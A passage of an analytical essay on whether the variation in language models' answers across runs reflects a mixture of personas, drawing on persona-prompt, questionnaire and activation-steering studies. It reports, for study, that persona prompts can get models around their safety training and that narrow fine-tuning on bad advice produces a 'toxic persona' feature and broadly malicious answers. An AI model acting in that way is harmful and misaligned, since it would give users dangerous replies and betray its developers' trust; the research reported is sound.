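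The shared direction also suggests a general yes/no signal. Armstrong estimated a version of it using only questions from other categories, such as foods and animals for a pair about politicians. In most models, this version accounted for most of the effect Armstrong could produce by editing the state at the first answer in a single layer. If the direction represented evidence about someone's character, it should depend much more on the question.

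The sign of a coupling depended mainly on how the second question responded to g, and hardly at all on how strongly the first answer moved the state along g. This also counts against a mixture, in which both questions have to matter equally. But the couplings can't be entirely one-sided, because the similarity between two commitment directions predicted them fairly well, and that similarity is the same in either order. Armstrong has data for both orders of every pair, and comparing each pair's two couplings would show how far they depart from the equality that a mixture requires.

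Many negative couplings may have nothing to do with either explanation. If a model has just called a tomato a fruit, it makes sense for the model to deny that a tomato is a vegetable. People of any character would do the same, because the two categories seem to exclude each other.

The couplings therefore look more like a general yes/no signal whose effect varies by question than like inference about a persona. I put limited weight on this for choice splits, though.

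In about two thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave the same answer to the second question at least 99% of the time when asked it alone, so there was little variation to explain. Only a fifth of the pairs had a leading answer below 90%, and nearly half of those came from the two smallest models. Opinions about tomatoes and chess also reveal little about character. Questions about risk or morality might give a different result if each model's answers to them varied substantially.

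### Longer sequences of answers

With more than two answers per run, a researcher can also check how the correlation changes with the distance between answers. A persona that lasts for the whole run affects the second and twentieth answers equally. For the two personas in the earlier example, any two answers have a correlation of 0.80. A model that copies its latest answer 80% of the time, and otherwise answers afresh, also has a correlation of 0.80 between neighbouring answers, but its correlation falls to 0.33 at a distance of five answers and to 0.11 at a distance of ten. This check would not distinguish a persona from a model that copies from all its earlier answers equally, like the Pólya urn.

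Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a check of this kind, along with a simpler one on the average answer. Both follow from the martingale property:

P(next item is z | items so far) = P(item k steps ahead is z | items so far)

The probability on the right averages over everything the model might write in between. If the property holds, a model doesn't change its predictions on average just by reading its own output. Any exchangeable sequence has this property, so a persona mixture with fixed weights and a repeated question must have it too.

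In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues gave models 50 random zeros and ones, had them continue the sequence, and compared the continuations with those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. Most models stayed within the expected range when the continuation was 25 items long, though GPT-4 often didn't. Violations were more common when it was 100 items long. The other models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Several models also failed with normally distributed numbers or with short descriptions of patients.

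Falck and colleagues concluded that the models' learning from examples in the context was not Bayesian. They also point out that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. A long questionnaire could therefore hide a persona that a short one would reveal. But they tested older models on continuing artificial data, which is quite different from answering questions in character.

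Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one context and measured the probabilities of the options at each step. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with a few answers sampled in separate runs largely prevented the drift.

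This drift is a problem for methods that repeat a question only two or three times. The earlier calculation that recovered two personas from three answers assumed that the share of A was the same each time, but all three answers would fall within the period of drift. Stable averages later on don't prove a persona mixture either. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and suggest that the earlier answers may show the model how varied its answers have been so far.

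*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model can violate exact exchangeability and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian model, as long as its probabilities stay close to the Bayesian ones along the sequence. A mixture of personas may therefore still be a useful approximation when the violation is small.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the property to written reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. For a Bayesian reasoner it shouldn't, because any predictable change should already be part of the initial belief. The study uses the term belief entrenchment for reasoning that tends to strengthen the model's initial leaning. Entrenchment could make a run look more decisive, and so more like the work of a firm character, even though the reasoning uncovered nothing new.

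### Correlations across models

Many studies report correlations between questionnaire answers across different models, which readers can easily mistake for evidence about personas. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality questionnaire, presenting each item in a fresh context. Across models, the correlation between ordinary and reverse-worded items was positive for all five traits, from 0.61 for agreeableness to 0.81 for extraversion. Among people, all five were strongly negative.

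Models that agreed more with statements such as "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with their opposites. Five models gave the same number for every item. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variance between models to such response habits, compared with 9% to 16% of the variance between people. The habits were weaker in proprietary models but didn't disappear.

These figures are good evidence against reading a model's questionnaire scores as its personality. But the percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show that habits account for 81% to 90% of what any one model does. If developers train their assistants to have similar personalities, traits vary little between models, and even modest differences in habits can make up most of the variance.

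They also say nothing about whether different runs of one model express different personas. If several models each answer two items many times, the overall covariance has two parts:

overall covariance = covariance between the models' averages + average covariance within models

The correlation between two items can be positive across models but negative within each model. Suppose 40% of one model's runs agree only with the first item, 40% only with the second, and 20% with both. Another model has the same two 40% groups, but its remaining 20% agree with neither. The first model agrees with each item 60% of the time and the second model 40%, so the model that agrees more with one item also agrees more with the other. Yet within either model, the correlation between the two answers in a run is −0.67.

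When each item has its own conversation, no two answers come from the same run, so the covariance within models can't reveal a persona. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models 300 questions about typical assistant behaviour, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and repeated each question 30 times. The answers showed five reliable factors, which are groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. But every answer came from a fresh conversation, so two answers from the same repetition are no more closely connected than two from different repetitions.

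Contreras found nearly the same five factors after averaging each model's answers over all its repetitions, which removes the variation between runs. The factors therefore describe how models differ from one another. They also had little to do with behaviour, since the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their replies.

Putting a whole questionnaire into each conversation would give 30 real runs per model, enough to detect two common and strongly opposed personas. The researcher would have to shuffle the items differently in each run so that order effects aren't mistaken for traits. The questionnaire would also have to include choices as well as self-descriptions, because a persona might describe itself as cautious and still take a gamble.

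## Whether persona instructions remove the split

A researcher can give the model a persona through a persona prompt, which is an instruction or background text, rather than wait for a persona to become apparent over several questions. If a model splits 60/40 between a safe £50 and a gamble, the researcher can tell it to answer as a cautious retired accountant in some runs and as a keen poker player in others. If the split came from a mixture of characters, fixing the character should remove it, so that nearly all the accountant runs choose the £50 and nearly all the poker player runs choose the gamble. If it came from noise that affects every character, much of it should remain whatever the prompt.

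Persona prompts can change a model's preferences, as they did when Mazeika and colleagues told a model which politician it was. But a change in preferences doesn't show how much they still vary between runs.

### Dividing up the variance

Suppose the model picks A with probability p under a given persona prompt, and m is the average of p over all the prompts. As with repeated questions, the variance of a single answer then splits into randomness under a fixed prompt and differences between prompts:

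m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

This time the researcher doesn't have to infer the groups, because they know which prompt each run received.

If 60% of the prompts make the model behave like persona X (p = 0.95) and 40% like persona Y (p = 0.05), the personas again account for 80% of the variance. If the model ignored its persona prompts, p would be the same every time and the personas would account for none of the variance.

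The percentage depends heavily on which prompts the researcher writes. If 90% of the prompts asked for X and 10% for Y, the same two characters would account for only 61%.

Small samples also inflate it. With n answers per prompt, the observed shares of A vary more than the true probabilities do:

expected variance of observed shares = variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / n

With three answers per prompt, a model that ignored its prompts completely would still seem to owe a third of its variance to them. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a study of how alike a model's personas turn out, corrects for this with the intraclass correlation:

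ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSB is the mean square between personas, MSW is the mean square within them, and k is the number of answers per persona. An ICC of 0.5 means that half of the variation comes from differences between personas.

### How much a persona prompt decides

Published estimates of the persona's share run from under 2% to over 90%, largely because the studies varied different things.

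- *Stable Personas* (2026) compared persona conditions of different intensity, using both the model's self-reports and observers' ratings of it.
- Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in 68 questionnaire items. For 31 of the models, they ran the same 30 profiles 20 times each.
- *Answering the persona, not the person* used 14,000 descriptions in its main experiment, each based on one respondent to the European Social Survey, and 15 questions about attitudes.
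- *The Chameleon's Limit* took three texts per persona and measured seven features of their language.
- *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) conveyed the persona only through the writing style of a complaint, and measured the probability of a monetary remedy.

| Study | What the model produced | Variance due to persona |
|---|---|---|
| *Stable Personas* | Self-reported and observer-rated scores | 92.3% and 89.5% |
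| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Questionnaire scores | 52% to 93%, median 87% |
| *Answering the persona, not the person* | Single survey answers | 69.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 73.1% (GPT-5-mini) |
| *The Chameleon's Limit* | Features of free text | 17% to 51%, depending on the model |
| *Same Facts, Different Remedy* | Probability of a monetary remedy | 1.6% |

A persona accounts for more of the variance in a score that combines several answers than in a single answer, because noise partly averages out. Suppose a persona affects ten answers equally and accounts for 40% of the variance in each. If the noise is independent across answers, the persona accounts for 87% of the variance in their sum. The results in the top two rows are therefore compatible with a lot of randomness in single choices.

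The effect of persona prompts also depends on the task. According to *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), earlier work found that they have little effect when a model labels texts but explain a sizeable part of its answers when it fills in a survey about itself. In the complaints study, the persona belonged to the person complaining, so the model was not asked to adopt it.

The figures for single survey answers probably understate how much the persona description determines the answer. They measure how well a statistical formula predicts the answer from the persona's attributes. Gemini ran at temperature 0, so most of the 30% that the formula missed can't be sampling noise. For GPT-5-mini, the variation between repeated runs equaled 12% of the variation among people that their profiles don't explain. That is roughly 15% of the model's own variance, so the description accounts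 for about 85%.

None of these figures shows a 60/40 split turning into 95/5 and 5/95. *Stable Personas* comes closest, because it includes a condition with no persona. It describes scores in that condition as unstable, with an average standard deviation of 4.45 between conversations. A persona mixture would produce this pattern, but so would a single chooser that is nearly indifferent until the prompt gives it a reason to prefer one option.

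### Persona prompts and the spread of people's answers

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, directly measured how concentrated answers are under a persona prompt. They told six models to answer as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile and to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions, such as pride or guilt, in four everyday situations. They ran each prompt 190 times.

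They converted the spread of ratings into an effective number of categories, using the entropy formula that Chawla and colleagues used to count components. The models averaged 2.79 categories for the American persona, 3.3 for the Mexican and 3.23 for the Chilean, compared with 4.94, 5.26 and 5.26 for people. Raising the temperature significantly changed the spread only in Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

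The models' answers were much more concentrated than people's, but they still varied more than those of a character with a fixed choice. For comparison, a 95/5 split has 1.22 effective categories and a 60/40 split has 1.96. The averages may also hide how little the model's answers varied on some prompts, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues report elsewhere that some answers had almost no variance.

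In a second version of the experiment, the models had to choose which of two emotions they would express more strongly, one that brings people together (such as friendliness) or one that asserts the self (such as pride). The six models chose the first kind between 45% and 69% of the time under the American persona, and between 59% and 97% of the time under the Latin American persona.

These percentages pool many pairs of emotions and several situations, so they may show a split even if the persona prompt made each choice consistent. A character that always chose friendliness over pride and always chose anger over shame would contribute to a 50/50 result. We would need the shares for each pair to know whether the split survived the prompt.

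The experiment also has no condition without a nationality, so it doesn't show whether or how the national label changed the model's original split. It does show that people who share a national label vary more than a model playing one of them.

### A clean collapse without a mixture

Even if persona prompts turned a 60/40 split into nearly 100/0 under one persona and nearly 0/100 under another, this would not show that the original split came from a mixture of those personas.

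A hypothetical model has a single leaning on each question, adds fresh noise at every choice, and follows instructions well. On the £50 question, its log-odds of choosing the safe option are 0.4, so it chooses that option 60% of the time. A cautious persona prompt adds 3 to the log-odds and a bold one subtracts 3, which changes the share of safe choices to 97% or 7%. If 59% of the prompts ask for caution, the persona prompts account for 81% of the variance. The real mixture of X and Y gives practically the same result, even though this model's unprompted runs contain neither X nor Y.

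If a persona instruction removes the split, this shows that the model can play a character with a definite preference. Few people doubt that current models can do this, since their training data includes many novels. The result doesn't show whether they play such characters without a persona instruction, which is the question here.

There is also evidence that a profile determines a persona-prompted model's answers more than it determines a real person's. *Answering the persona, not the person* calls this over-determination. A respondent's profile explained only 19.2% of the variance in real people's answers, but about 70% in the answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini. Two Danish nurses of the same age with similar values may well disagree about immigration, but a model tends to give both the typical answer for their profile. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated human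 average for a profile, but only 0.28 with the answers of the person behind it. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

Even if an unprompted run expresses a character, that character may have less definite preferences than one produced by a prompt. Inferring unprompted characters from prompted ones would then overstate how much of the split a mixture can explain.

Prompted characters may also be too simple. The 15 attitudes varied along nearly ten effective dimensions among people but only about five among the models' personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė similarly found that models' questionnaire scores were too closely related to count as measures of separate things in 67% of the subscale pairs they could test, compared with 33% for people.

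One explanation they suggest is "persona-collapse", in which a model reduces a detailed profile to one general direction, such as "hardworking", and answers every similar-sounding item accordingly. The term does not refer to a split disappearing. They also suggest that the model may pick a number early in its reply and keep reusing it. Both are hypotheses, and either could happen in their main condition, where all 68 answers came in one reply.

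Some of the consistency did depend on the models answering the whole questionnaire in a single reply. For five models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also split the questionnaire into 12 separate calls and repeated the profile in each. The largest shift in scores was a standardised effect of 1.26, in Llama 4 Maverick. Splitting the questionnaire should have changed little if the profile alone had fixed the character.

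Encouragingly, the correlation across profiles between ordinary and reverse-worded items in their data was negative in all 31 models with repeated runs, as it is among people. Meyer and colleagues had found positive correlations when they compared different models with no persona. Persona prompts can evidently create differences in something like a trait, beyond differences in how readily the model agrees.

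### Empty, irrelevant and reworded personas

A persona prompt describes a particular character, but it also includes an instruction to play a role, adds text to the context and uses particular words. The test is about the effect of the character, so it needs controls for the other three.

An empty persona is an instruction to answer as a person, without specifying which person. If this instruction alone moves the split from 60/40 to 80/20, the baseline for the persona-prompted answers should be 80/20.

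Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report such a comparison from a study by Peng and colleagues, who built "digital twins" of real survey participants. A twin is a model that receives information about one person and tries to answer new questions as that person would. Accuracy was 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the largest possible miss, and the results covered 164 outcomes:

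| Information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic variables | 0.746 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 |
| Random answers | 0.629 |

Nearly 90% of the improvement over random answers came without any information about the person. This counts against digital twins, but it shows very little about choice splits. Suppose people divide evenly on a yes/no question. A model with an empty persona that answers at random will match about half of them. A model that gives each persona a firm answer unrelated to that person's real one will also match about half. The accuracy is the same even though the persona has removed all the randomness in the second case.

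An irrelevant persona adds a detail with no bearing on the question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's test for bias is a good example. They changed one field of a profile at a time. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the person's gender moved them by only 0.06, and men and women didn't differ in the human sample. So the models weren't just reacting to any change in the text.

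Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They gave seven models information about a user's age, gender or ethnicity before asking for advice or a judgement. These personas describe the user rather than the character the model plays, but the study includes a baseline without any persona. On moral dilemmas from an online forum, adding any persona cue made the models agree less often with the forum's verdict, by up to seven percentage points. Without an irrelevant persona for comparison, a researcher could mistake a shift like this for a change of character.

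The last control is to describe the same character in different words. The variance then has three parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + average variance of p between wordings of one persona + variance of the personas' averages

If five descriptions of a cautious person all give shares of A between 90% and 97%, it is reasonable to attribute the model's choices to the caution, but a range of 45% to 97% means the wording affects those choices more than the character does.

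In *Stable Personas*, differences in prompting explained less than 1% of the variance. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* found nearly the reverse. Two language models each rewrote the complaints in the style of different personas, and 47% of the variance within a complaint depended on which model did the rewriting. Another 39% came from particular combinations of complaint, persona and rewriter, and most of that was probably due to the paraphrase. A researcher with only one set of rewritten complaints could easily have mistaken some of this variance for an effect of the personas.

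Weeber and colleagues compared six ways of conveying one persona, including a name, an explicit statement and an earlier conversation. Results from the different cues correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.96, but the cues differed in how often they produced significant differences between personas. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, a name in the system prompt produced one significant difference, earlier conversations with real people produced nine, and an explicit statement by the user produced 20.

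The correlations are high because most of the variation is between questions and a cue rarely turns a clear yes into a no. But for choice splits, the small movements are what matter. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern with three descriptions of a native speaker. The main effects kept their direction, but their size and statistical significance depended on the wording.

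### Labels, past answers and life stories

Most persona prompts consist of demographic labels, which leave much about a person unspecified. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and Collier in which such variables usually explained less than 10% of the variance in how people labelled texts. A label like "woman, 34, Ohio" therefore fits many different people. If the split persists under that label, a defender of the mixture view can say that it covers both cautious and bold people.

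Adding detail to a persona doesn't automatically help. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 full personas at temperature 0 and compared its answers with those of the real people on 133 items. The model's average answer to each item followed the human average fairly well (r = 0.774). But after subtracting the averages, the model's answers explained only 4.44% of how individuals differed. The model did better on people's support for policies than on most other subjects, so a persona prompt may strongly affect answers to some questions and have little effect on others.

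The form of the information also matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German survey and tested them on 183 questions. At the fullest level of detail, all three models were more accurate when given a person's earlier answers as a dialogue than when given a written summary, with or without explicit reasoning. Such a dialogue also resembles the later part of an ordinary run, when earlier answers have already revealed the persona, if there is one. However, as discussed in the previous section, a model may copy earlier answers without inferring anything about the character.

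Kang's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), instead uses long life stories and base models. A base model answers an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" with a first-person backstory, which then goes into the context before the survey questions. Kang reports that the resulting answers came closer to the distribution of American opinion in Pew surveys than those from other persona methods, and were more consistent with one another. Later experiments used longer, interview-style backstories, and an instruction-tuned model rejected incoherent ones.

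Kang argues that much of the reported failure of simulated respondents comes from telling an assistant to play a part. On this account, base models have learned a mixture of many people's voices, and further training suppresses it. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a supporting result by Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made models less like people across several model families and that adding personas to a chat model didn't improve its predictions of individuals.

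If this is right, the persona test measures different things in the two kinds of model. Giving a base model a backstory narrows down who is writing, as the theory that models average over characters describes. Giving an instruction-tuned model a persona may only show how the Assistant imitates, say, an accountant, which would tell us little about why the Assistant, speaking for itself, takes the gamble in 40% of runs. The splits people most want to explain come from instruction-tuned models.

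All of these studies also measure personas by how closely their answers match human answers, but the characters in a model's mixture, if it has one, needn't match any human population.

### Testing the weights on new questions

A stronger test makes the prompted personas predict the unprompted splits. Let p(q, k) be the share of A on question q under persona prompt k, and s(q) the share without any persona prompt. If the unprompted model is a mixture of these personas, then

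s(q) = Σₖ w(k) × p(q, k)

with the same weights w(k) for every question. The researcher fits the weights on some questions, requiring them to be non-negative and to add up to 1, then fixes them and predicts the splits on the rest.

Suppose the cautious prompt gives the safe £50 a share of 95% and the bold prompt gives it 5%. An unprompted share of 59% implies weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the two prompts give a fixed-rate mortgage shares of 90% and 20%, the unprompted share should be

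0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62

The instruction-following model with a single leaning per question passed the simpler test but can fail this one. On the £50 question, its share is 97% with the cautious prompt, 7% with the other prompt and 60% with neither, which implies a weight of 0.59 for the cautious persona. Suppose its unprompted share on a second question is 80%, or log-odds of 1.4. The same prompts add or subtract 3 from the log-odds, giving shares of 99% and 17%. A weight of 0.59 then predicts an unprompted share of 65%, 15 percentage points too low.

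A mixture of the two personas can sometimes be ruled out without fitting weights. If the model picks the fixed rate in 97% of unprompted runs but in 90% and 20% of runs under the two persona prompts, no weighted average of 90% and 20% can reach 97%.

The test needs many more questions than personas. With 14,000 descriptions and 15 questions, some set of weights would reproduce almost any set of splits, so a close fit would not be evidence of a persona mixture. The test also needs questions on which the personas clearly disagree, and the mixture should predict the splits better than an alternative does. For choices between investments, the alternative could be the formula with a single level of risk aversion, fitted to the same unprompted answers.

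A failed prediction might only mean that the researcher left out the right personas. A defender of the mixture view can always add another persona, but each one adds a weight to fit, and the expanded mixture still has to predict answers to questions not used in the fitting.

Success would not be conclusive either, because single answers can't show whether a character lasts. The same weights should therefore also predict how answers combine within an unprompted run. In the example, the safe £50 and the fixed rate should occur together in

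0.6 × 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 51.7%

of runs, compared with 36.6% if the answers were independent. The checks for copying from the previous section would apply here too.

None of the persona studies discussed so far makes this comparison. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the most similar method. It groups human-written texts by similarity, has a language model summarise each group as a persona, and learns how often to use each persona prompt. It also adds an example text to every prompt and learns which examples suit which persona. The language model stays unchanged.

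This method produced text much closer to the human originals than other prompting methods on news articles and on restaurant and film reviews. On a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical distributions, it scored between 0.83 and 0.87 on four data sets, while the best competing method on each scored between 0.61 and 0.77. The examples may account for much of the improvement, since Bui and colleagues say that persona prompts alone are often insufficient.

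But they fit the weights to human texts, so the weights describe a population of reviewers and not the model's own unprompted behaviour. They also let the weights change with the input, because critics review more art-house films and casual viewers more action films. That makes sense for imitating reviewers, but in a test of the mixture view, weights that change freely could fit any result. Adapting the method to such a test would mean fitting one set of weights to all of the model's unprompted answers.

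Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė may already have suitable data. Besides the runs with full profiles, they collected 100 questionnaires per model with no profile, each containing 68 answers. If those are independent samples, one could group the profiles into a few personas, fit the personas' weights on two of the questionnaires and predict the answers to the others. The no-profile prompt still asks for a Lithuanian employee, so the result would concern a mixture of employees.

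A researcher can avoid fitting weights by having a base model write its own backstories, because the model then also determines how often each kind of character appears. The researcher would measure the share of A after each of several hundred backstories and compare the average with the share when the model answers without one. If the model is a mixture with fixed weights, the two should agree, provided that the request for a backstory doesn't itself favour some characters. Kang's method doesn't make this comparison possible because it selects backstories to match the demographics of the United States, which replaces the model's own weights with those of the US population.

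## Looking for the persona in the model's activations

Persona prompts show which characters a model can play on request. A researcher can examine the model's activations to learn whether such a character also influences its choices when nobody has asked for one. If some runs express a cautious character and others a bold one, the activations should differ between those runs in a way that helps predict the model's later choices.

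### Directions for traits

A model's activations are the lists of numbers its layers use to represent each token. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, has 48 layers, and each layer represents a token with 5,120 numbers. A direction v is a list of the same length as an activation h. Multiplying h by v entry by entry and adding up the products gives the activation's position along that direction.

To find a direction for caution, a researcher collects texts by cautious speakers and texts by bold ones, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

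v = average of h over the cautious texts − average of h over the bold texts

Armstrong's commitment direction came from the same kind of contrast, with Yes and No in place of the two sets. A researcher can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while it writes:

new h = h + m·v

A positive m should make the text more cautious and a negative m should make it bolder.

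In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor, strengthen or suppress the trait. Later researchers built ten such vectors, one for each end of five personality traits, and combined them.

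A persona vector is evidence that a model can express a trait, but not that ordinary runs differ in that trait, because the researcher computes the vector from texts arranged to differ. The vector also depends on which texts supply the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) distinguishes three common sources: an instruction and a question, the same plus a reply that shows the behaviour, and the reply alone. If the reply is included, the vector may partly record content already in the text.

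### What would count as evidence

Before the model has written anything, 100 runs of the same prompt have the same activations, by the same-state argument. A probe therefore gives the same reading in all of them and can't sort them into cautious and bold runs. At most, it can find a representation of several open possibilities, such as a weight of 0.6 on a cautious speaker.

The runs' activations can diverge after the first token that differs. If a researcher plots each run's position along the caution direction, two separate groups would suggest two personas, and one broad hump would suggest a continuum. But groups can also reflect differences in wording, which activations encode too. If half the runs begin with "Okay" and half with "Alright", they will form two groups along some direction, whatever the personas are.

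Besides separating texts, a persona variable should give similar readings for differently worded texts that express the same character, and those readings should predict answers to questions the model hasn't seen yet. For example, a probe trained on choices between £50 and a gamble should also help predict which mortgage the model chooses.

Shifting the variable should move many choices together and, if the characters are decisive, make each choice nearly certain. A single chooser can pass this test too, if steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of every cautious answer. The two cases differ in where the shares level off. Take the earlier personas who choose the safe £50 in 95% and 5% of runs and the fixed-rate mortgage in 90% and 20%, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose steering adds or subtracts 5 on the log-odds scale:

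| What steering changes | Question | No steering | Towards caution | Towards boldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the personas | Safe £50 | 59% | 95% | 6% |
| Weights of the personas | Fixed rate | 62% | 90% | 21% |
| Log-odds of each answer | Safe £50 | 59% | 99.5% | 1% |
| Log-odds of each answer | Fixed rate | 62% | 99.6% | 1% |

However strong the steering, the share of runs in which a mixture picks an option must stay between the lowest and highest shares among its personas. Steering towards caution should also weaken the correlation between answers in the same run, because nearly every run would then have the same persona. For two questions like the one about £50, the correlation would fall from 0.80 to about 0.07.

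### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, computed an activation vector for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt. They then discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations over the rest to get its vector.

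Surprisingly few directions, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance in these vectors. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants, and the model's default replies lay close to the consultants' end. The roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis, which has nearly the same direction as this one, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

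Steering along the axis changes how firmly a model keeps to its usual character. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering toward the Assistant made all three models less likely to give harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around their safety training.

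So the axis captures a broad trait that the models can express. Because the roles came from different prompts, this doesn't show whether the trait varies between runs of one prompt.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the position of activations along the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Activations stayed near the Assistant's end in conversations about coding or writing, and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position.

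This is some evidence against the idea that a character forms early in a run and persists, at least along this axis. But the simulated user wrote different messages in each conversation, and the published trajectories are averages over up to 100 conversations, which would hide any separate groups. Repeating one conversation many times with the user's messages held fixed would be more informative.

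In another experiment, position on the axis did predict a later answer. The models first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received an unrelated harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. A persona variable should be predictive in this way, but here the researchers had assigned the personas. The axis also leaves out much of what defines a character. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful replies.

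### Features that respond to characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for characters without listing them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary for GPT-4o contained 2.1 million features.

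The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice in one narrow field. This training also makes the model behave badly in other areas. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers with no more than 10% of replies incoherent.

The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the measured rate of misalignment was still zero.

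It is less clear whether the feature shifts choices together, as one character would. The feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the pattern of misbehaviour in any of the retrained models. These results look more like several traits in different amounts than one villain with fixed answers.

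*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up on other models, also found more activity in features for role-play and sarcasm, and less in features for the Assistant's identity. But most of the features that changed strongly had no apparent connection to alignment. Many were about particular tokens or the structure of a prompt or conversation.

These comparisons between models use activity averaged over many prompts. An average can't distinguish a trait, where a model is slightly toxic in every run, from a persona mixture, where it is thoroughly toxic in, say, a fifth of runs. The values for individual runs could distinguish the two.

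### Prompts and steering as changes to one belief

In the averaging formula for persona mixtures, each new sentence is evidence that raises or lowers the log-odds of a persona. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering also changes these log-odds, by altering how probable the persona was before the model read any text.

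Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of 1,000 statements, each associated with a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The model had to answer whether it would make each statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to answer "Yes" can't explain the results. The researchers inserted up to 128 examples answered in character before the question and steered the model at different strengths.

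If N is the number of examples and m the steering strength, their formula for the probability of the persona's answer is

P = σ(a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α))

where σ is the logistic function and b is the model's initial leaning. The other fitted constants are a, for the effect of steering, and γ and α, for how quickly the examples add up.

Steering and examples can substitute for each other. For instance, with invented values of a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model would reach a probability of 50% after 16 examples without steering, nine at a steering strength of 1, and four at a strength of 2.

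The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues also report results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

A single running total that both text and steering can change is close to what a persona mixture requires. But the formula equates the probability of the persona's answer with the model's belief in the persona, which assumes that each persona always gives its characteristic answer. If the cautious persona always chose the safe option and the bold one never did, the share of safe choices would equal the cautious persona's weight. Steering that weight would then give the same curve as steering one chooser's log-odds, and the rows of the table above would no longer differ.

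The same approach also worked on a task with no character in it, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the tone of financial sentences. The "belief" in the formula could therefore be about what sort of answer the context calls for rather than a persona. Because the examples came from existing data sets instead of the model's own runs, the experiment measures how a model takes up a trait from its context, not which persona an ordinary run would have expressed.

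### Predicting how a run will end

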